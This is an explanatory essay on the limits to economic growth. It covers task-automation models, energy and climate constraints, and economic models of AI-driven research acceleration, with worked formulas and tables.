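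The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect the truth to lie in between. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones shows growth of 13 percent in 2040 in the fast case, up from 9.6 percent in the March paper.

In the long run, growth depends on what happens to the last few tasks.

- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital.
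- If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and all income goes to labour.
- If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays near 36 percent and growth keeps rising for a long time.

If AI follows past patterns, these three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Growth speeds up in all of them, even in the one that ends at 0.5 percent. So neither an acceleration over the coming decades nor a long spell of ordinary growth would show whether growth has a ceiling.

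The 0.5 percent figure for people's improvement is a weak point, because the authors chose it by introspection. Their accounting for private business puts that improvement and all other sources together at −0.1 percent or less. If people don't get better at the remaining tasks, income eventually plateaus.

The case in which human tasks never quite vanish has a formula of its own:

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

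Here *n* is population growth and Φ (phi) measures how strongly extra output feeds back, through research and automation, into more output. When AI follows past patterns, Φ is about 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, income per person would then eventually grow by 19 percent a year, though the economy would take far longer than a century to reach that rate. The forecast is very sensitive to Φ. With the same population growth, long-run growth is 9 percent if Φ is 0.9. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. In the fast case Φ is 2.06.

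The formula also depends on population growth, which the authors assume stays at 1 percent forever. World population will probably peak this century. If Φ is below 1 and population stops growing, the formula gives long-run growth of zero, as in the semi-endogenous models without automation. So in this model, whether AI can replace population growth as the source of progress depends on whether Φ is slightly below or slightly above 1, and the data are not enough to determine which.

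### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has weak links too. Charles Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Benjamin Jones makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), suggesting that bottlenecks may limit growth even if AI automates much of research. Charles Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as focusing on the share of research costs that automated tasks make up.

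The formula for infinite productivity also applies to research. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up half of research costs, and σ is 0.3, effective research effort is multiplied by 2^(0.3/0.7), a 35 percent increase. Because β is 3, technology ends up about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise be. If the tasks make up 90 percent of costs, effort is multiplied by 2.7 and technology ends up 39 percent higher. In both cases the growth rate eventually returns to what it was. These figures again leave out the effect of researchers moving to the remaining tasks.

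Continuing automation would do much more than a single burst. Suppose that each year machines take over 2 percent of the research tasks that people still do, that they are practically unlimited at those tasks, and that researchers move to the remaining ones. Effective research effort then grows by 2/(1 − 0.3), or 2.9 percent a year, with a constant number of researchers. That is close to the 3 percent needed to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. If the number of researchers shrank by 1 percent a year, technology would still grow by about 0.6 percent a year, so a shrinking population would not lead to a plateau.

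This lasts only while machines keep taking over new tasks. If 5 percent of research tasks always need people, the process ends about 150 years after a time when people did all of them. By then effort has risen about 70-fold and technology about 4-fold. After that, progress again depends on the number of researchers.

Automation may already have helped in this way, since better instruments and computers have taken over many research tasks. That could be one reason American growth held up for so long while ideas were getting harder to find.

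### Would general-purpose machines remove the weak links?

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes:

- Firms have strong reasons to aim innovation at bottlenecks, but in the model each new idea improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern.
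- The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI has no separate role.
- AI may make research itself more efficient, so estimates of β from the past may not hold.
- AI agents increasingly resemble digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment.
- On some tasks people and machines may work together, so that better machines also raise people's productivity.

His point about β is the most damaging. If AI made ideas easier to find, so that β fell from 3 to 2, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and even the cautious version of the model would predict explosive growth. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether AI has this effect. Joint work between people and machines also matters, because it could let people improve faster than 0.5 percent a year even at tasks that machines never take over.

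The argument about bottlenecks is less persuasive. Firms have always had reasons to remove expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate of automation already includes the results. Adding digital workers would matter little unless they could do tasks that no machine in the model can, because the model already assumes that machines can completely replace people at any task the machines can do. Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

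The model also has a fixed list of tasks that people have always needed to do, such as tilling the soil. An invention such as the tractor only provides a new way to do one of them. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which new products bring new tasks and found that many of the predictions were similar. They also note that when tasks are complements, adding one can lower output, because it adds another potential weak link. But if new products mostly use the work that machines do well, people could spend more on them and less on the products held back by human work, which would correspond to a higher σ.

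Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, instead disputes the assumed speed of automation. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because he thinks robots will be able to do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. In his view, automation was slow in the past because each machine did only one thing, and AI systems have broken that pattern by transferring what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show such a break. McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

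McCluskey is right about the model. If machines can do everything, no task improves at human speed, and growth explodes even with σ at 0.3. He disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about when machines will be able to do the last tasks. The paper's examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth.

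His evidence is strongest for cognitive work. He relies on measurements by the research organisation METR, which show that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, and those tasks are done on a computer. He claims the pattern will carry over to physical work, but the record so far is a reason for caution. Charles Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

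McCluskey also accepts that people may keep doing some jobs, such as dementia care or sports, but thinks industrial expansion won't require them. That may be true of factories, but GDP includes these services too. If goods become almost free and people spend most of their income on care and live performance, growth in GDP per capita will depend on those services even while factory output grows explosively.

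McCluskey still expects weak links after 2030, mostly physical ones such as limited energy. The elasticity of substitution would then matter again, because a slow-growing energy supply can limit output in the same way that slowly improving workers do.

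## Do energy, materials and the environment set a limit?

Neither side of the debate over physical limits to growth thinks that energy and material use can grow forever on a finite planet. They disagree about whether GDP can keep rising once energy and material use stops growing.

### How long energy use could keep growing

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy starts from the world's present energy use of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). He assumes growth of 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical rate and means a tenfold rise every century. In roughly 400 years, energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in about 1,300 years it would match the Sun's entire output.

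His figures hold up. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight, or 9,600 times present energy use. If energy use grew tenfold each century, it would reach that level in about 398 years.

Waste heat sets a similar deadline. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the surface temperature with this equation:

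T = ((S + p) / 4b)^(1/4) + 33

T is the temperature in kelvin. S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs and p is the heat people release, both in watts per square metre of the Earth's disc. S is about 960 and p is now about 0.14. The constant b (5.67 × 10^−8) links temperature to radiation. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of its disc, and the 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect.

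| Years from now | Energy use | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 TW | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 TW | 0.9°C |
| 300 | 18,000 TW | 9°C |
| 400 | 180,000 TW | 65°C |

Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after about 417 years. Solar panels mostly avoid this problem, because the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than arrives. Growth in energy use therefore reaches a limit at about the same time with or without solar power, unless people move industry into space.

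Murphy expects energy growth to end much sooner than this, because population growth and fossil fuels drove most of it. He notes that the growth has already weakened over the past 50 years.

### More than one world economy per atom

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* applies similar arithmetic to GDP. After 8,200 years of 2 percent growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass gives at most 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies as large as today's.

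The calculation is right, but it rules out only growth at a constant percentage rate. If the economy instead grew each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2 percent of its present size, it would be 165 times as large after 8,200 years. It would run into the same problem only after a vastly longer time.

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* replies to readers who objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. Even *This Can Go On*, a response to Karnofsky, accepts that 2 percent growth for 8,200 years seems unfeasibly high. In an online discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter who wrote a paper with the philosopher Anders Sandberg argues for a more basic limit, which the two estimate from the most efficient way physics would allow a computer to emulate a human brain. If value has to be somebody's experience, and a given amount of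 matter can support only so many minds, then value is finite too.

That argument is stronger for human welfare than for GDP. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing each year's goods with those of the year before, and multiplying thousands of these comparisons together doesn't show how much better off people are.

### Can income keep rising on a fixed supply of energy?

Economists usually reply that GDP measures the value of output, not its mass. A new phone can be worth far more than an old one of the same weight, and a better computer program needs no extra material. Data on energy use partly support this argument. According to Murphy, the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1 percent a year, so GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year while energy use has grown by 2 percent.

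Murphy's first answer is that efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. At 1 percent a year, a threefold improvement takes only about 110 years.

His second answer concerns what people spend on physical goods. Suppose energy, food and materials make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and the rest grows fast enough to raise the total tenfold every century. After a century the physical half has shrunk to 5 percent of the economy, and after two centuries to 0.5 percent. Essential goods would then be almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, since one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling somewhere, and that growth stops when it does. If the share can't fall below a quarter,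 for example, the economy can at most double.

He may well be right that the share has a floor, but a floor wouldn't necessarily stop growth. Because spending is price times quantity, energy's share can stay constant if energy becomes more expensive relative to everything else, while the quantity and quality of other things keep rising. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of its parts, weighted by their shares of spending. If physical goods always took a quarter of spending and never grew, and everything else grew by 2 percent a year, GDP would still grow by 1.5 percent a year.

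A plateau requires the opposite, a fixed resource that takes an ever larger share of spending, like care in the example of Baumol's cost disease. This happens when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive software also gives the height of this plateau. Suppose energy takes 5 percent of income, its supply stays at today's level, and everything else becomes infinitely productive. Income then rises by a factor of:

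(1/0.05)^(σ/(1−σ))

The factor is 3.6 if σ is 0.3, 20 if it is 0.5 and 8,000 if it is 0.75. Doubling the energy supply, or the efficiency of its use, doubles the height of the plateau. A smaller population would also raise the plateau for income per person, since fewer people would share the energy.

The disagreement is therefore about how well other things can replace energy when it is extremely scarce relative to them. Heating a house or moving a load takes some minimum amount of energy however clever the design, which suggests that substitution eventually gets hard and that Murphy is right about an eventual plateau. But the formula allows a plateau anywhere from a few times today's income to thousands of times, so it barely narrows down the level.

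### "The Limits to Growth"

The best-known forecast of physical limits is *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and colleagues published in 1972. Hansson's *The climate is doomed* describes it as 12 scenarios based on computer simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model linked population, farm output, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution.

Most of the scenarios ended in collapse before 2100, often around the middle of this century. Industry and population kept growing after they passed what the planet could support, because the effects of depletion and pollution arrived decades late. Doubling the assumed resources and adding better technology, recycling and strict pollution controls did not prevent a decline. Collapse was avoidable only if governments limited industrial output and births matched deaths from 1975 on.

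Economists strongly criticized the report. They usually respond to such forecasts by arguing that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes.

Murphy thinks it is too early to dismiss the model. He cites a 2021 study by Gaya Herrington and says that actual data have not yet departed significantly from the scenarios that collapse, but do rule out the report's best case, in which growth levels off safely. This is weak evidence for a collapse, because a scenario that collapses around 2050 grows for most of the time before then, and matching its growth phase can't confirm what follows. The model also tracks physical quantities and leaves out money, so it doesn't directly forecast GDP per capita.

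### Has GDP growth separated from emissions and materials?

Decoupling means that GDP grows faster than resource use or pollution. It is relative if emissions grow more slowly than GDP, and absolute if they fall while GDP rises.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by about 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from −1.5 to +0.6 percent, so emissions could still rise slightly. The conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the study, attributes about half of the projected fall to the war and doesn't rule out a rebound in 2027, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026).

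Growth in fossil emissions slowed from about 3 percent a year in the 2000s to 0.8 percent over the latest decade, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025). Total emissions, which include deforestation, grew by 0.3 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before. Global emissions are therefore growing more slowly than GDP (relative decoupling) but not yet falling (absolute decoupling).

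*Global carbon budget*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, counts 40 economies that significantly cut fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade, according to We Demain. A country can cut its own emissions by importing goods it used to make, and Murphy cites a study that found this explained much of Switzerland's decoupling of growth from energy use. But moving factories abroad can't explain why global emissions have slowed.

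The difficulty is cutting emissions quickly enough. The growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would cause. The world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, less than four years' worth at the current rate. If world GDP grows by 3 percent a year, cutting emissions by 5 percent a year would require emissions per dollar of GDP to fall by almost 8 percent a year, about three times as fast as over the past decade.

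Materials may be a harder problem than energy, because no technology replaces steel or copper the way solar panels replace coal. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) reviews a sceptical literature, including a 2020 paper by Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis that it summarises as finding no real-world evidence for green growth. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) calls green growth "speculative" and suggests cutting consumption, especially where it is highest. The 40 economies are evidence against the strongest version of this view on emissions, but they don't show that total material use can fall while GDP grows.

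### What faster growth from AI could do to the climate

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In one scenario AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other it affects growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| | No AI | Like earlier IT | Like the Industrial Revolution |
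|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per capita in 2100 | 1.8 percent | 2.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost, weak climate policy | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share of AI's gains lost, best carbon tax | – | 3.6 percent | 1.1 percent |

*Emissions and warming assume weak climate policy, with a global carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year.*

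AI raises emissions in this model because data centres use a lot of energy and because the economy gets bigger. AI also saves energy elsewhere, but not nearly enough to offset this increase. To do so, it would have to reduce the carbon emitted per dollar of output by about 28 percent in the first scenario and 90 percent in the second.

Climate damage therefore offsets part of the gains from AI without stopping growth, and good policy prevents most of the loss. Two features of the model weaken this conclusion. It has no separate energy sector, so it can't show the effects of an energy shortage. It also assumes that damage rises smoothly with temperature, which nobody can check at the 4.2°C of warming in the faster scenario.

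O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are much more pessimistic. They expect a rebound effect, in which more efficient production leads people to produce and consume more. If AI led to explosive growth, they argue, the size of the economy would outweigh any efficiency savings, and the environmental damage could be catastrophic. They add that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimates of how far people can safely disturb systems such as the climate. They don't model these effects, and their picture of AI's environmental impact is explicitly hypothetical. But Ye and colleagues' emissions figures support the basic point that, without strong policy, growth outpaces efficiency gains.

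O'Neill and colleagues propose legal caps on resource use. The caps would make the limit a political choice, and the income lost would again depend on σ.

### When the limits could matter

The physical limits are centuries away only if growth stays near its present rate. The table shows how long growth at various rates would take to reach Murphy's limit on energy use and Karnofsky's limit on GDP.

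| Growth a year | Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | One of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 920 years | 16,100 years |
| 2 percent | 460 years | 8,100 years |
| 10 percent | 96 years | 1,700 years |
| 30 percent | 35 years | 610 years |

At growth of 1 or 2 percent a year, these limits matter little this century. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient and cover 1 percent of the Earth's surface would supply roughly ten times the energy the world uses now, enough for about a century of Murphy's 2.3 percent growth. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds to the complaint that a limit thousands of years away hardly matters. He takes the view of an observer billions of years old, to whom today's growth has barely begun. This is a good reason to see modern growth as temporary, but it doesn't help forecast the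 next fifty years.

Explosive growth would reach energy limits sooner. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year along with GDP, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by nearly 1°C within 18 years, and energy use would equal all incoming sunlight after 35 years. Energy use per dollar would have to fall far faster than its historical 1 percent a year to postpone this by much. Physics doesn't rule out explosive growth but probably limits it to a few decades on Earth. Bottlenecks in building power plants and chip factories could slow AI much sooner.

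Even ordinary growth eventually needs different resources. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that growth of 3.5 percent a year makes the world economy about 30 times larger in a century. He says there aren't enough of the resources we now use to produce that much.

Climate damage and rising resource costs can reduce income within decades, but they mostly don't set a ceiling on it. If warming lowered income in 2100 by 10 percent compared with a world without it, growth until then would be about 0.14 percentage points a year slower. That is a large loss, comparable in size to several of the smaller causes in Vollrath's account of the American slowdown. Climate damage would set a limit on growth only if it kept increasing as fast as technology improved.

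## Could AI remove the limits that labour and human intelligence set?

In Solow's model, each new machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to operate the machines. In semi-endogenous theories, the number of researchers can't grow fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. AI and robots that could do any job would ease both shortages, because companies can build machines and copy software much faster than a population can grow.

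### Machines that do all the work

If machines can do every task, a new machine no longer needs a worker, and twice as many machines make twice as much output. This is the AK model that Solow doubted, with a reason for the constant returns he found implausible:

Y = A × K

growth rate of K = s × A − δ

Here A is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, *s* is the share of output that people save, and δ is the share of their value that machines lose to wear each year. If people save 20 percent and machines lose 5 percent, an A of 0.4 gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. An A of 0.8 gives 11 percent. Growth of 30 percent needs an A of 1.75, which means machines produce goods worth their own price in about seven months.

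Full automation alone doesn't guarantee fast growth. American capital is worth about three years of output, so A is about one third, and the formula gives growth of only 1.7 percent a year. But under full automation, a one-time improvement in technology raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in Solow's model it raises only the level of income. Continuing improvements therefore make growth accelerate.

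This happens even if ideas get much harder to find. Suppose research receives a fixed share of output, λ is 1 and β is 3, the value that fits American data. If the stock of machines starts out growing by 3 percent a year, its growth rate passes 11 percent after about 35 years and 30 percent after about 50. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who review models of this kind, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it on its own.

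Machines also need land, energy and materials, which people can't accumulate as easily. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira that covers this case as well as partial automation:

long-run growth of income per person = g / (1 − α)

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when a third of income goes to machines and 10 percent when 90 percent does. If fixed natural resources take 5 percent of income and machines take the rest, growth eventually reaches 20 percent. But with the same rates of saving and wear as before, an economy whose machines start out growing by 3 percent a year would take more than a century to get halfway to that rate.

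### Why two centuries of automation did not speed growth up

Zeira's formula implies that growth and capital's share of income both rise as machines take over more work, yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and his co-authors explain this stability by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in Baumol's cost disease. In their model, each newly automated task raises capital's share, while falling prices for the tasks that machines already do lower it.

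The two effects can cancel out. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, income per person grows by 2 percent a year in the long run without any other technical progress. In the chapter's example, workers still earn about two-thirds of income even when almost no tasks are left for them. AI could then continue the old pattern without speeding it up.

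The same reasoning applied to research can rule out explosive growth. But this result depends on how fast machines take over tasks compared with how fast capital accumulates. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows enough to choose between the possible assumptions. Jones and Tonetti later tried to measure how fast tasks are being automated, and much of the debate since has been about whether AI will change that speed.

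### A replacement for population growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) linked this work to the loop that Kremer described, in which more people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and output supported more people, until births fell in richer countries. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, extra output could buy more AI systems, and the loop would resume.

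The number of AI researchers could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a group that includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate it in three steps:

- OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day.
- In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours.
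- Dividing one by the other gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers. But the estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop using those computers to serve customers.

A one-time increase of this size would raise growth only temporarily. With β at 3, if the number of AI researchers instead kept growing by 30 percent a year, technology would grow by 10 percent a year for as long as that lasted. Long-run growth would then depend on how fast companies could add computing power and whether AI could do every part of research, and no longer on births.

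Davidson considered the objections that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside anything on record, that no part of the economy shows signs of it, and that the models imply infinite output at a definite date. The last objection shows that the equations must eventually fail, but it doesn't show at what growth rate they would. Critics have also pointed to scarce energy, land and capital, and asked how much superhuman ability would be worth. Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible this century. He expected stagnation if AI fell short because, as Jones argues, the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

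### Research that speeds itself up

AI research could have a faster loop of its own, because better AI software can improve the next version within weeks. The idea production function shows when this would lead to acceleration. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that research effort R is proportional to A^m. Then:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β), which is proportional to A^(λm − β)

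The growth rate rises with A only if λm is greater than β. The literature expresses this as a ratio, called the returns to research effort:

r = λm / β

If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so m is 1. The larger workforce speeds up progress, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it down. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the effect of the larger workforce is stronger, and continues at a slowing pace if r is below 1.

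| β | r | Length of the fourth doubling | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 64 years | 85 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 months | 2.6 years |

*Time for software quality to double, if the first doubling takes one year and λ and m are both 1.*

If AI research were as hard as research in the economy as a whole, the loop would fade quickly, however many AI researchers there were. Acceleration would therefore require ideas to be much easier to find in AI than elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research.

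Averaging the three fields gives λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If r stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The same formula reaches infinity two months later, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point, and nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

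A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r delays the tenfold speed-up only to about 23 months, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the high λ.

The uncertainty about r is more serious. The 90 percent ranges for the three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some gains that looked like better software may have come from more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a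 model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Full automation of research lies in the future, but AI already helps its developers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this help is enough for progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

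1. The return to research effort, which is λ/β. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it to 1.
2. The response of AI capability to software efficiency, which they put at 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and take its exponential.
3. The increase in research productivity from one more point on that index.

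The third quantity, the productivity gain per point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. If engineers gained almost nothing from AI at that time and now work four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). That is below the 15 percent threshold, and the researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

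The conclusion is sensitive to the threshold, which would drop to about 10 percent if the return to research were 1.5, in the middle of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts the growth of software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But if engineers work only twice as fast, each point adds 4 percent, and the loop is too weak in all three cases. Each point's contribution also seems to be rising as models improve, so today's figures don't rule out acceleration in the next few years.

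### Chips, experiments and data

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. About 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham's team cites. If better software doubled the number of AI researchers but the computing power for experiments stayed the same, research effort would less than double.

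This lowers m in the ratio r. If thinking and experiments are equally important, and research effort grows only with the square root of the number of AI researchers, then m is 0.5 and an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7. That would be enough to stop the acceleration.

The evidence on experiments is inconclusive. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results depend on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, a software loop can't sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments already predict some results at larger scale, and better researchers might find ways to rely on them more, but nobody has shown how far this can go.

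Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. Cunningham's team describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but raising quality above the amount of compute has no effect. With 10 units of compute, better algorithms can raise capability from 10 to 100, but any further gain requires more compute.

Data could be another bottleneck. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which people and machines produce data as they work, and machines learn from it. Machines can eventually take over nearly all tasks, but without new capital the share left to people shrinks more and more slowly. If that share is inversely proportional to time, for example, it takes nine times as long to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent as it took to reach 10 percent. When the economy can also accumulate machines,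 growth still becomes explosive in their model, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages stagnate because machines learn to replace workers from the data those workers produce.

### When people still do part of the research

The ratio r describes full automation, but AI may take over research gradually. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of software progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on research tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks.

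In the long run, AI can keep raising research effort only if it becomes both more capable and more efficient. Assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, if AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited computing raises total research effort at most about sixfold, because people must still do the other half. At 90 percent automation, the limit is about 370 times, or about 27 times with an elasticity of 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti. Greater capability raises the limit, but without greater efficiency, a fixed number of chips would have to cover ever more tasks.

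Tadepalli calculates separate returns for progress in capability and in efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to last. He estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2, based on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.5. Progress accelerates indefinitely in 49 percent of his simulations, including 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and none of the fifth with the slowest.

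In this model, people always do some of the research, but progress can still explode because their share of the tasks keeps shrinking. If that share stopped shrinking, even at a few percent, progress would not explode. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so 49 percent is too high if experiments are a bottleneck.

### From better AI to faster GDP growth

GDP growth could stay slow even if AI software improved very quickly. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and the design of algorithms. Cunningham's team calls these narrow capabilities, and they are enough for AI to keep improving its own software. Economic output depends on broad capabilities, such as judging an unfamiliar situation or working with people, which could improve much more slowly. Even infinitely productive software would add only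 about 2 percent to American GDP, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula.

Even the software loop might produce only a short burst of progress. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. That would happen if the improved process came to need no computing power. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

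Physical steps also cause delays. Chan and his co-authors note that AI could design a vaccine much faster, but somebody still has to manufacture it and give it to each patient.

Other feedback loops connect AI to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many research sectors that improve one another's productivity. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Together, these loops can overcome diminishing returns even when none could alone. In Cunningham's version of the condition, a software loop with strength 0.6 fades on its own, but it becomes self-sustaining if spending on training adds 0.3 and spending on chips for research adds 0.2, because the total of 1.1 exceeds 1.

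In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research with only 5 percent automation in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Real output can't become infinite, and the simulation assumes that recent trends in AI continue, but it shows that explosive growth can begin before automation is broad. The group also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks quickly enough. This result therefore differs from Jones and Tonetti's slow case mainly in the assumed speed of automation. The slow case extends the historical rate, while AI research has been moving much faster.

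The loops outside software are slower but may be stronger. Forethought, a research group, judges, without estimating from data, that the software loop alone has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration once AI does the research. It gives the loop through better chip designs 65 percent and the loop through building more chip factories 80 percent. Chip factories take years to build, so acceleration through hardware would reach GDP later than acceleration through software.

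### When growth follows computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens once AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. Output then becomes a simple sum:

Y = a × computing power + b × labour

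where *a* and *b* measure what each unit adds.

Suppose computing power and people each contribute 50 units of income at first, computing power grows by 10 percent a year and the population stays constant. Income grows by 5 percent in the first year. After 25 years, computing power contributes 542 units and people still contribute 50, so income grows by more than 9 percent a year and people earn 8 percent of it. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do their work. Labour's share keeps falling toward zero, although nobody's wage has to fall.

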